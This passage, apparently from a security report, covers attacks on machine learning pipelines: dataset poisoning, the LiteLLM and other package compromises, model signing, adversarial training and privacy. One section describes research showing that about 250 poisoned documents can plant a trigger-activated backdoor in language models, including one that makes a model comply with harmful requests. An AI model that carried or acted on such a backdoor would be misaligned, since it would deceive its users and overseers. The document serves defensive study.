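Developers who train on data from the open web face the same problem on a much larger scale. Before 2023, research on poisoning mostly assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways for an outsider with little money to get harmful examples into a real dataset.

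Because of storage costs, privacy or copyright, publishers of large image datasets often release only an index of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images. In what Carlini and colleagues call split-view poisoning, an attacker changes the content at an address after the publisher has indexed it. This can be as simple as buying an expired domain name. At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets with hundreds of millions of images each.

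The attack needed an even smaller share of the dataset. The researchers simulated it on their own copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, and training a model on the result. They left the captions unchanged because an attacker who buys a domain cannot change the captions in the index. The model misclassified the targeted image in 60% of attempts. Attempts to make a safety filter treat a chosen image as sexually explicit succeeded more than 90% of the time.

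To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, they bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests, without serving any images. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that somebody had already carried out the attack, and found none.

A hash check stops this attack. The publisher records the digest of each image when indexing it, and the user's download tool discards any image whose digest doesn't match. Someone who buys the domain later cannot make a poisoned image with the same digest.

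However, websites often resize or recompress images, which changes the digest just as poisoning does. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset of 3.3 million images from 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original digests. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, although the researchers found no sign of poisoning among them. A perceptual hash, which stays much the same when an image is resized, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match the original's hash.

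The other attack, frontrunning, targets datasets built from snapshots of sites that anyone can edit. Wikipedia's volunteers often revert vandalism within minutes, but Wikipedia published snapshots on a known schedule and copied articles in a predictable order. The researchers could usually predict to within about half an hour when a given article would be copied. An attacker could make a harmful edit just before then, and the snapshot would keep it even after a volunteer had reverted it on the live site. Without making any edits, the researchers estimated from past records that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, although bans and limits on editing would have lowered that figure.

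Wikipedia could remove about 90% of malicious edits from each snapshot by holding it for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before releasing it, compared with 50% if it waited five minutes. Hashing a snapshot does not help against these edits, because they are already in it when it is hashed.

### What dataset publishers do and what agencies recommend

Carlini and colleagues warned the publishers, and by the May 2024 revision of their paper six of the datasets came with SHA-256 digests of the images, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions 3M. The researchers also added an option to check digests to img2dataset, the tool which made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. But three large datasets that appeared after the warning (MMC4, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC) had no digests. Digests also protect users only if the download script checks them. Two older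 datasets of faces had included digests for years, but the researchers found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them.

The NSA guidance of May 2025 covers both attacks but repeats the researchers' cost and share figures, so it is not independent evidence of how easy they are. It recommends that publishers attach a digest to every item and that users discard any item that fails the check. It also recommends that publishers periodically download their own data again, check what has changed, and remove or flag the altered items. This could keep some harmlessly altered items in use, since a publisher who confirms that a website merely resized a picture can issue a new digest for it. For snapshots, the agencies recommend a random order or a delay for review.

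The agencies have much less to offer for general web crawls, where nobody has a trusted original to hash. They suggest accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them. They advise organisations without the resources to check such data not to use it until better infrastructure exists. Few developers of large language models could follow that advice, because their models depend on web text. The agencies also want suppliers to certify that their data contain nothing known to be compromised, but such a certificate cannot cover poisoned data that nobody has found yet.

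### How many models are signed, and who checks

Signing was very rare on Hugging Face, the main model hub, when researchers first counted. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in 132 of 63,182 repositories, or 0.21%. Schorlemmer and colleagues judged only 20.2% of Hugging Face signatures to be sound, compared with 68.5% on Maven, a registry of Java packages. Each Hugging Face signature also covered one change instead of the whole model, so a repository could contain both signed and unsigned changes. Signing is more common in ordinary software, though still limited. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion recorded changes to software projects.

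These counts of models predate the signing format that Maruseac and colleagues describe. NVIDIA now uses the format to sign every version of the models in its own catalogue, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle hub has integrated it too. Decisions by hubs are likely to matter more than further warnings. Schorlemmer and colleagues found that nearly all packages on Maven had signatures because Maven requires them, while news of major attacks had no visible effect on how often people signed. Good tools affected the quality of signatures, and only the registry with dedicated signing tools had no unsound ones.

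There is less evidence about how often anyone verifies signatures, and it comes mainly from AI coding tools. *Nothing Breaks* (2026) examined 9,659 changes that AI agents had made to files that automate building and releasing software. Only 23 (0.24%) mentioned a program that verifies signatures, though the true rate could be higher because some projects may verify elsewhere. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) asked six models to install packages, some with valid trust signals and some with forged ones. None ran a verification command, and more expensive models were no more reliable. The study recommends building the check into the software that runs the assistant instead of relying on the model to run it.

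Even a user who verifies a model's signature may be checking a different file from the one they run. Many people run quantised language models, whose weights are stored with fewer bits so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. A third party usually does the quantising, and the original developer's signature does not cover the new file. The third party can sign it, but a dishonest one could plant a backdoor and still produce a valid signature.

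The way to catch this is to repeat the conversion from the original weights and compare digests. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 200 most downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a common format for quantised models. None of the 198 that contained usable files recorded enough information for an outsider to run this check. By contrast, independent rebuilds can reproduce more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux.

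The gap looks fixable. No repository recorded the build environment, partly because the GGUF format has no field for it. Liu and Tsai chose four repositories that disclosed their other inputs, worked out two missing settings, and reproduced seven of eight files exactly on ordinary PC processors. A build attestation could record those settings. It would not protect against original weights designed to misbehave once quantised, because a correct conversion would reproduce the harmful file.

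### The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026

Signature checks assume that nobody can forge a signature without the private key. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to finish moving their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

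A team that signs its models therefore cannot tell whether its own signature scheme is among those affected. If it were, an attacker who learned how to exploit the weakness could alter a model and forge the developer's signature on it, and the registry and serving machines would accept it. Signatures made years ago would also be at risk. ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems* reports that the NSA already warns of "trust now, exploit later" threats from quantum computers. A mathematical shortcut could have the same effect without one.

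Teams can prepare without knowing which algorithms are weak. On 2 December the NSA told operators of US national security systems to list where they depend on digital signatures and to make sure they can change algorithms, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. A machine learning team could make the same list for its datasets, code, models and the old versions it keeps for rollback. The May 2025 guidance had already recommended quantum-resistant signatures for training data. NIST's standards include one such scheme, ML-DSA, and Eurasia Review's *The NSA’s Quantum Warning Should Change What The World Buys* reports that NIST reaffirmed its confidence in those standards on 3 December. A scheme designed to resist quantum computers can still be insecure. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026)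 described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme that no production system relied on.

A model's signature is fairly easy to replace when it sits in a separate file, because the weights don't change. The team should do this while it still trusts the old scheme. Once attackers can forge the old signatures, a valid one no longer shows that a stored model is the original, and the team would have to check the model against a digest kept where the attacker could not reach it. After the change, the serving machines must also reject signatures made with the old scheme, or an attacker could still get a model accepted by forging one.

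## What recorded attacks and surveys of practitioners show

The case for putting pipeline controls first depends on many attackers going through the pipeline and on ordinary security controls stopping them. In the best-documented recent incidents, attackers went through a pipeline and ordinary controls could have stopped them, but one victim had already installed many of those controls. The attackers mostly wanted passwords and access keys, and published accounts do not mention tampering with the victims' models.

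### Two attacks on LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open source gateway, a program that passes an application's requests to models from many providers. It is a good target because it often holds the keys to its users' accounts with those providers. Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* (2026) reported more than 95 million downloads of LiteLLM a month.

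On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of the LiteLLM package on PyPI, the main public store of Python packages. The malware searched each computer for cloud passwords, encryption keys and database logins and sent them to the attackers. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company behind LiteLLM, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* how they think it happened. Their build server ran Trivy, a security scanner that attackers had already compromised. LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to an exact version, so the server ran a bad copy. Every step of the pipeline shared one environment, which also held the long-lived passwords for publishing releases, so the scanner could read them.

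PyPI quarantined the two versions after about 40 minutes, but the damage was already large. In August, the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153 GB archive of stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). These links do not prove that anyone broke into the companies' systems.

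Pinning the scanner, or running it in an environment without the publishing passwords, would probably have stopped the attack. Pinning also protected customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image (a ready-made bundle of the program and everything it needs), because the image used pinned versions, according to a company statement quoted in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*. Vulnerability scanning is an ordinary security control that Sotiropoulos recommends, but here it gave the attackers a way in because the scanner had access to passwords it did not need.

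By 30 March the company had a new release pipeline with isolated environments and stronger security gates, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists further controls in place by October, including signed Docker images and a rule that only an account tied to one office laptop could publish. Despite these controls, an attacker published another malicious version on 21 October.

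The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises LiteLLM's own analysis of the attack. In May, somebody put a file containing a master key in a public code repository. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key. On 10 October, the attacker used it to enter an experimental platform for AI agents. There they found an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's account on GitHub, which stores LiteLLM's code and runs its pipeline. They used this token to obtain two engineers' tokens.

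Earlier that week, the company had relaxed the laptop rule so that two engineers could send out daily bug fixes. Any two engineers could now release a version if one started the process and the other approved it. The attacker used one stolen token to start a release and the other to approve it.

The attacker had also changed the release process to take its code from a lookalike repository, Berri-AI instead of BerriAI. LiteLLM's own pipeline therefore built and signed the malicious version, so checking the signature would not have helped. But Help Net Security reports that the Docker image's build records included the lookalike repository's name. Anyone who had compared that name with the expected one before installing the image could have rejected it.

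The malicious version received about 49,000 downloads in less than two hours. About four and a half hours after the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models they could use at the victims' expense.

Cancelling one key in May, or giving the agent platform a token with fewer permissions, would probably have prevented the October attack. Both are ordinary controls, and the company had already decided to cancel the key. Its experience shows that a list of installed controls can be a poor guide to how well a pipeline is protected. It does not show how often ordinary controls work, because nobody knows how many attacks the new pipeline prevented between March and October.

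### Other packages, a model hub and an exposed platform

The elementary-data package, which data teams use to monitor their pipelines, has more than a million downloads a month. In April 2026 an attacker compromised it without first stealing a password. As its maintainers explain in TechRadar's *Top open source PyPI package with over 1 million downloads each month*, the attacker submitted a proposed code change. A flaw in one of the project's automated workflows let text from outsiders run as a command. According to Techzine's *Malicious Python package poses new supply chain threat* (2026), this gave the attacker the project's signing keys and account tokens, which they used to publish a version that looked almost exactly like the official one.

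That version stole passwords and keys from anyone who ran it and remained available for about twelve hours. The maintainers removed the faulty workflow and replaced their keys. They could have prevented the attack by treating proposed changes as untrusted text, or limited it by keeping publishing keys away from any workflow that an outsider can start.

Attackers keep using this method. In November 2026, Microsoft's official package for building AI agents was hijacked, as Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*. According to Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes*, the malware ran every time Python started and searched for logins to Microsoft's cloud and software build systems. With those logins, an attacker may be able to publish more malicious packages.

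Attackers have used model files in much the same way. *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes* (Hawkins and Thompson) mentions more than 100 models on Hugging Face that contained a reverse shell. When somebody loads such a model, the shell connects their computer to the attacker's and lets the attacker run commands on it. The paper does not report how many people loaded the models or what they lost. A team that accepted only weights-only files would have been safe from this attack.

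In the ShadowRay attacks of September 2023, the attackers did not need to trick anybody because a platform for running machine learning jobs did not properly check who was connecting to it. Patel and colleagues report that the attackers took over computing power and stole data. The operators could have prevented this by requiring a login or keeping the platform off the public internet.

In all these cases, an ordinary security measure would have stopped the attacker or made the attack much harder. However, the missing measure is easy to identify in hindsight. LiteLLM fixed the weaknesses that the March attackers used, but in October an attacker got in another way.

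### Attacks that need no break-in

Users can also poison a model's training data just by using it, without stealing keys or altering packages. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter, which learned from its conversations. Users sent it abusive messages, and within 24 hours it was posting abuse of its own. Stricter access controls on the training pipeline would not have helped, because Microsoft had invited these users to talk to the chatbot. Microsoft would have needed to filter what the chatbot learned from, or to review each update before release.

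Model extraction may also have happened on a large scale. Patel and colleagues mention the allegation that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its V3 model using repeated unauthorised queries to OpenAI's models. If so, DeepSeek needed only the access that any customer has. The relevant defences would be limits on queries and checks on who sends them.

Detailed public accounts of evasion attacks come more often from researchers than from victims. Patel and colleagues describe how the security company Skylight got malicious files past malware detectors, and how researchers at Palo Alto Networks defeated a model that recognises web addresses generated by malware. Patel and colleagues also list bypasses of identity checks among documented incidents.

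The most common evasion attack may be one that hardly anyone records as an incident. Hawkins and Thompson give spam as an example, and a company that receives a thousand spam emails a day does not report each one.

### MLOps platforms as targets

An MLOps platform brings data, models and release controls together, which makes them easier to protect but also easier to steal for anyone who can log in. Hawkins and Thompson of X-Force Red, an IBM team that simulates attacks on companies, studied what an attacker with valid login details could do on the commercial platforms Azure Machine Learning, BigML and Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

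In each of their scenarios, the attacker first gains a real user's access by tricking a data scientist into approving a login, finding an access key in a public code repository, or taking a token from an engineer's computer. The attacker then uses the platform's normal functions to list the available projects and download whatever models and datasets the account can reach. An attacker with permission to change training data can also poison it. The attack does not require a flaw in the platform, which responds as it would to the real user.

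This was an exercise, so it does not show how often such attacks happen. But LiteLLM made the same mistake as in the BigML scenario by publishing its master key, and the attacker who found the key then gained control of all its code repositories.

The research implies that a platform can increase the harm from one stolen login. If all 30 data scientists at a company can download every model, an attacker who fools one of them can take every model, but would get much less if each could reach only their own project. The research does not show that teams would be safer without a platform. Data scientists who keep datasets on laptops and shared drives can lose them to the same phishing email, and may have no log of the theft.

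Detection may be harder than prevention here, because an intruder with a valid login can look like an employee doing their job. Hawkins and Thompson found few public rules for detecting misuse of these platforms, and they released a tool that lets companies simulate the attacks and write their own detection rules. A sensible rule for the spam filter might raise an alert when an account that normally opens one dataset a week downloads twenty in an hour.

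### Real incidents and exercises in MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a non-profit research organisation in the United States, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. ATLAS also includes case studies that describe attacks step by step. Some of these describe exercises by researchers, so not all of them show how real attackers get in.

The number of case studies in MITRE ATLAS has grown quickly. MITRE's *October 2021* (2021) lists 15, and its *Updates* (2025) gives 33 for September 2025. EC-Council, a company that trains security staff, counted 57 in August 2026. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that a project with banks, technology companies and security firms helped add more than 20 case studies, and that ATLAS now publishes updates every month.

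EC-Council calls all 57 case studies "real-world", which is misleading because the two that MITRE added in October 2021 describe research. In one, academics planted backdoors in models inside mobile apps, and in the other, researchers at an antivirus company fooled its malware detector. Both exercises used real products, but no criminals were involved and nobody lost money.

MITRE does make the distinction for techniques. It labels a technique "feasible" if research suggests it would work, "demonstrated" if a red team (people who attack a system with permission) or researchers have used it successfully, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. Cunningham and Dotter describe a website filter that sorts techniques by this scale. A team choosing defences could start with the realized techniques that apply to its own system, then add demonstrated ones where a successful attack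 would be especially harmful.

Neither the total number of case studies nor the scale measures how common an attack is. One incident is enough to make a technique "realized", however often attackers use it. The monthly additions also reflect what contributors choose to submit.

### Why pipeline attacks are easier to count

A malicious package leaves evidence that is hard to remove. The attacker who targeted LiteLLM in October deleted the pipeline's logs, but thousands of people had already downloaded the malware, and several security companies analysed it. By contrast, if the border service's model fails to recognise an aeroplane, its operators may never learn it was there.

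Victims also choose what to disclose. The maintainers of a public package have to warn their users to change their passwords. A bank that finds criminals have fooled its fraud model has less reason to publish the details, which could embarrass the bank and help other criminals. Public records therefore probably overstate the share of attacks that target open source software rather than private models.

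Security companies produce much of the data on how often attacks occur. Techzine cites research by ReversingLabs that found a 73% rise in malicious open source packages in 2026. ReversingLabs sells tools for finding such packages, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. A company that scans more packages will also find more malicious ones, even if attackers are no more active. The figure may still be right, and the rise is consistent with the year's incidents, but it doesn't measure the risk a particular team faces.

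Early reports can also get the entry point wrong. In its first account of the October attack, LiteLLM suspected a recently patched software vulnerability. By 23 October it had identified the entry point as the master key that nobody had cancelled. People using a database that recorded the first explanation would conclude that faster patching was needed, but faster patching would not have prevented the attack.

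The recorded incidents are strong evidence that pipeline attacks happen and can affect thousands of organisations at once, but weak evidence of what share of all attacks go through the pipeline. They also do not show that evasion is rare.

### What practitioners report

Surveys could reveal attacks that never become public, but most have been small. For a 2020 study, Kumar and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations. Its main finding, as summarised by Kakkad and colleagues, was that most of the machine learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure machine learning systems. This finding is about preparedness and does not show how often they were attacked.

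Grosse and colleagues (2023) surveyed 139 practitioners and asked more directly about attacks. They found that organisations had more defences if they had already encountered threats or thought themselves likely targets, but found nothing that predicted which organisations would encounter a threat. Both surveys predate the 2026 package attacks and much of the current use of large language models, so they describe past conditions better than present risks.

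The survey by Kakkad and colleagues appeared in 2026 but is much smaller. They questioned 12 professionals online, recruiting some at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and others through a university's alumni network. Five had come across security vulnerabilities in machine learning projects they had worked on. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, so these five had not necessarily seen an attack.

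The researchers also asked the eight participants with experience of neural networks which kind of attack they thought best described the danger. Five chose poisoning, two chose evasion (altered inputs) and one chose reverse engineering of the model. This gives some support to the idea that practitioners worry more about the pipeline than about evasion, but poisoning would have lost its majority if one person had answered differently.

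Participants with a background in security were more likely to be concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. The researchers made six such comparisons, which increases the chance of finding a link by luck, and the results for security would not remain statistically significant after a standard correction for this. When asked what security practices might affect, about two thirds of participants chose the model's accuracy. That worry makes sense for adversarial training but not for access limits or signing, which don't change the model.

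For the academic side, Kakkad and colleagues recruited 15 students interested in security and had them try two practice challenges, one of which involved poisoning a chatbot's training data. The students then answered questions mostly about the challenges and how they learn. The professionals had answered different questions, so the study cannot show whether industry and academia disagree about which attacks matter.

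Even in larger surveys, respondents would define attacks on machine learning differently. Kakkad and colleagues cite interviews by Bieringer and colleagues at small companies, where participants often did not separate attacks on machine learning from other security threats. If researchers ask such people whether anyone has attacked their machine learning system, some will count a stolen laptop and others will not. Researchers would do better to ask what happened, how the attacker got in and what it cost, and then classify the incidents themselves.

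### Do ordinary security controls reduce incidents?

The evidence about ordinary computer systems is better. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviewed 18 studies that compared real organisations' security controls with their security outcomes. Eleven came from industry, mostly insurers and security companies, and seven from academia.

The controls that did best were reducing the attack surface (the parts of a system that an outsider can reach) and installing security updates quickly. One of the studies, by the insurance broker Marsh, compared companies' answers about eleven controls with their later insurance claims. The table shows six of these controls. Hardening means closing unneeded connections and switching off unneeded features, and privileged access management means controlling the accounts with the most permissions.

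| Control | Reduction in claims (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Hardening | 5.58 |
| Privileged access management | 2.92 |
| Monitoring of computers and other devices | 2.23 |
| Security training | 1.76 |
| Email filtering | 1.56 |
| Multi-factor authentication | 1.44 |

Companies that hardened their systems were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim. The top two controls also apply to the incidents described above. Taking a platform off the public internet would have helped against ShadowRay, and tighter control of the owner's account would have helped LiteLLM in October.

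Multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity as well as a password, was the least effective of the eleven controls in Marsh's data, although a Microsoft study found that it reduced the risk of account takeover by 99%. Woods and Seymour suggest that companies may apply it inconsistently, which would leave some accounts exposed, or that Marsh's larger clients may face more capable attackers.

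They conclude that how an organisation implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has the control. Later data from Marsh support this. By 2025, 91% of the organisations in its data had endpoint detection and response, software that watches computers for signs of an attack. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* reports that just having it no longer set a company apart. The number of computers it covered still made a difference. According to Actuarial Post's *Incident response planning is a key cybersecurity control*, each additional 25% of workstations and laptops covered was associated with a further 10% fall in the likelihood of a breach.

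One 2023 IBM study comes close to testing MLSecOps. Of the 26 factors it examined that might affect the cost of a data breach, a DevSecOps approach was associated with the largest saving. But the study covered ordinary software, and it measured what breaches cost, not how often they happened.

Most of these studies also cannot separate the effect of a control from the effect of being a well-run company. For example, 69% of ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. The extra login step does not restore locked files, so companies that use it probably paid less often because they also tend to have better recovery plans. In a study of web hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network, and dozens of security measures explained only another 3%.

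The available data also determine what researchers can study. An outsider can scan a company's web servers but cannot see who has permission to change its training data, so there are more results on web servers. Woods and Seymour both held positions at Coalition, a cyber insurer whose report is among the 18 studies. They acknowledge the commercial interests behind the industry data, but point out that the best-performing controls are routine work that is hard to sell as a product.

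None of the 18 studies looked specifically at machine learning pipelines, and the review has no results for signing artefacts or tracking datasets. Even for ordinary systems, *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that cybersecurity has no coordinated way to test whether its measures work at scale. The review therefore supports starting to protect a pipeline with fewer exposed services, prompt updates and tight control of powerful accounts, assuming that an MLOps platform is similar enough to other business software. That assumption is reasonable for attackers who steal a login or exploit an unpatched server, but it doesn't hold for those who only send inputs to the model.

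## Defending the model itself, and what pipeline controls cannot stop

Even if the spam filter passes every pipeline check described so far, a spammer can reword a message until it gets through, or mark their own messages as "not spam". A customer can use queries to copy the filter or to find out whether a particular email was in the training data. The company has to defend against these attacks by changing the training data or the training method, or by adding controls around the deployed model.

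### Training a model to resist altered inputs

The usual model-level defence against evasion is adversarial training. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the model's average error on the training examples small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the error small even after an attacker has altered every example in the most harmful way allowed:

min_θ E [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

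The input is x, its correct label is y, and f_θ is the model with weights θ. The loss L measures how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker adds a change δ to the input, and its size ‖δ‖ cannot exceed a limit ε. The inner "max" is the largest loss that any allowed change can cause, E is the average over the data, and the outer "min" means that training looks for the weights that make this worst-case average as small as possible.

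Suppose a spam filter is a linear classifier that measures three features of an email, each on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplies them by weights of 3, −2 and 1, and adds the results. The filter marks any email that scores above 0 as spam. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.1 lowers the score most by reducing the two features with positive weights and raising the one with a negative weight, each by the full 0.1. The score then falls by 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6. A spam email that originally scored 0.5 now gets through, but one that scored 0.7 is still caught.

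In general, the attacker can shift the score by up to ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights (6 in this example). That sum grows with the number of features. Even a 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 values, so changes too faint for a person to notice can add up to a large shift.

To resist this attacker, the filter has to put each email on the correct side of zero by more than ε‖w‖₁. Dropping features that help the attacker more than the filter makes this easier, but halving all the weights does not, because it halves the scores too. Suppose the filter has 100 weak features, each with a weight of 1, and each typically moves an email's score 0.05 in the right direction. Together they contribute 5 points, but an attacker who can change each by 0.1 can take away 10. Adversarial training would teach the filter to ignore these features, and it would then make more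 mistakes on ordinary email. This is one reason adversarial training tends to reduce accuracy.

No simple formula gives the worst change to a neural network's input, so developers search for it with an attack. The most common attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes the input slightly in the direction that raises the loss fastest, trims the total change if it exceeds the limit, and repeats. Every step needs another pass through the model, so training against a ten-step attack takes roughly ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

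The defence also covers only the kind of change the developers chose. A model trained to resist faint changes across a whole image may still fail when somebody puts a sticker on a road sign.

### How robust current models are

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) publicly ranks defended image models. It reports clean accuracy, measured on unaltered images, and robust accuracy, measured on images altered by AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The table compares the top model on two of its tests with an undefended model. CIFAR-10 consists of small pictures in ten classes, and the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and the limit is 4 steps.

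| Test | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Most robust | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet | Most robust | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet | Undefended | 76.52% | 0.00% |

Adversarial training clearly works, since the attacks fool an undefended model every time, but they still fool the best CIFAR-10 model on about a quarter of the images. Progress has also slowed. In an older copy of the RobustBench ranking, robust accuracy rises from 44.04% for a 2018 model to 65.87% for a 2020 model. The current leader dates from 2024 and was still first in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026).

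The table makes the loss of clean accuracy look smaller than it is, because the undefended models in it are fairly old and small. On ImageNet the defended model even appears more accurate. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes a fairer comparison by matching 186 defended models with undefended ones. Where both had exactly the same architecture, the defended models were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate, depending on the test. The best undefended model on CIFAR-10 gets 99.5% of images right, and the most robust model makes about twelve times as many mistakes on ordinary images.

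A team can recover some of the lost clean accuracy by giving up some robustness. One entry in the ranking by Croce and colleagues combines an ordinary model with a robust one and reaches 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Adversarial training could also make the border service worse at its main job if it has to spot aeroplanes in fog. In a demonstration on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog, Croce and colleagues found that an undefended model got 74.4% right, while three adversarially trained models got between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of image damage, but the developers should test its effect on their own images before they retrain the model.

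### Poisoned data from permitted sources

Hash checks do not detect poison that was in the data from the start. The harm such poison can do depends partly on how much of it an attacker needs. Researchers used to describe that amount as a percentage of the training data, which implied that large language models would be hard to poison, because 0.1% of their training data is more text than most attackers could insert.

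In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published evidence that the percentage of poisoned data is the wrong measure (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). As is normal, larger models got proportionally more text, at about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text at random, meant to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish whenever it saw a trigger phrase. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text, to separate the effect of the amount of clean text from that of model size.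 With three runs of each combination, they trained 72 models in all.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model tested, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where developers train an existing model further on a smaller dataset. The researchers planted a backdoor that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests when a prompt contained a trigger. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. Without the trigger, the model behaved normally and did about as well as before on standard tests.

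The study does not show that 250 documents could do serious harm to a commercial model. Gibberish is easy to teach and fairly harmless, and more complicated behaviour may need more documents. The researchers also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the original training would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. The largest commercial models are much bigger than 13 billion parameters, although nothing in the results suggests that size protects them.

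A team should therefore not treat a large dataset as protection in itself. An alert that goes off when 1% of the training data looks suspicious would miss an attack like this by a wide margin. Limiting how much each source can contribute makes more sense because it directly restricts the number of poisoned examples. The spammer with 50 free accounts would then have to open many more, which the mail company has other ways of noticing.

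### Filtering training data

Data filtering means removing suspicious examples before training. A simple filter might delete duplicates, random-looking text, or emails whose labels differ from those of very similar emails. A more elaborate one uses another model to score each example for harmful content. Filtering is the most direct defence against poisoned data from permitted sources, and defenders can use it without knowing who the attacker is.

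Even a good filter may let enough poisoned documents through, because the attacker needs so few. If 250 are enough and the filter catches 90%, the attacker can submit 2,500. A stricter filter would also remove more clean documents. The 13-billion-parameter model's training text is equivalent to about 150 million documents of the same length as the poisoned ones, so wrongly removing 1% of clean documents would discard about 1.5 million.

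Those losses may be uneven. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) warns that defences against poisoning can make a model worse for minority groups in the data. For example, a spam filter's developers might remove genuine emails in a rare language from the training data because those emails look unlike the rest.

A filter also sometimes cannot find the cause because no single example contains it. Souly and colleagues cite work in which a model learned a secret response to a prompt, although neither the prompt nor the response appeared in its training data. Two papers from late 2026, *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues) and *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues), found that harmful training data can pass a safety screen or look weak when researchers test it alone.

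Filtering can fall short even when nobody is attacking. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied why some unwanted habits of Google's Gemini models, such as confusion about the date, survive attempts to filter them out of the fine-tuning data. Another model had written the answers in that data, and much of the problem seemed to come from that model. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the habit, but deleting the prompts did not. This suggests that the source of training data can matter as much as what a filter finds in it, which is a reason to keep the lineage records described earlier.

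Because filters miss things, teams also need to test the finished model for backdoors and be able to recover from an attack. Eykholt and colleagues point to a 2022 method that traces a model's misbehaviour back to the training examples that caused it. The spam filter's team could use such a method to find the first emails responsible, then use its lineage records to find the rest.

### Limiting what a model reveals about its training data

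Under differential privacy, the main defence against membership inference, a model should come out almost the same whether or not any one record was in the training data. Formally, a randomised training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

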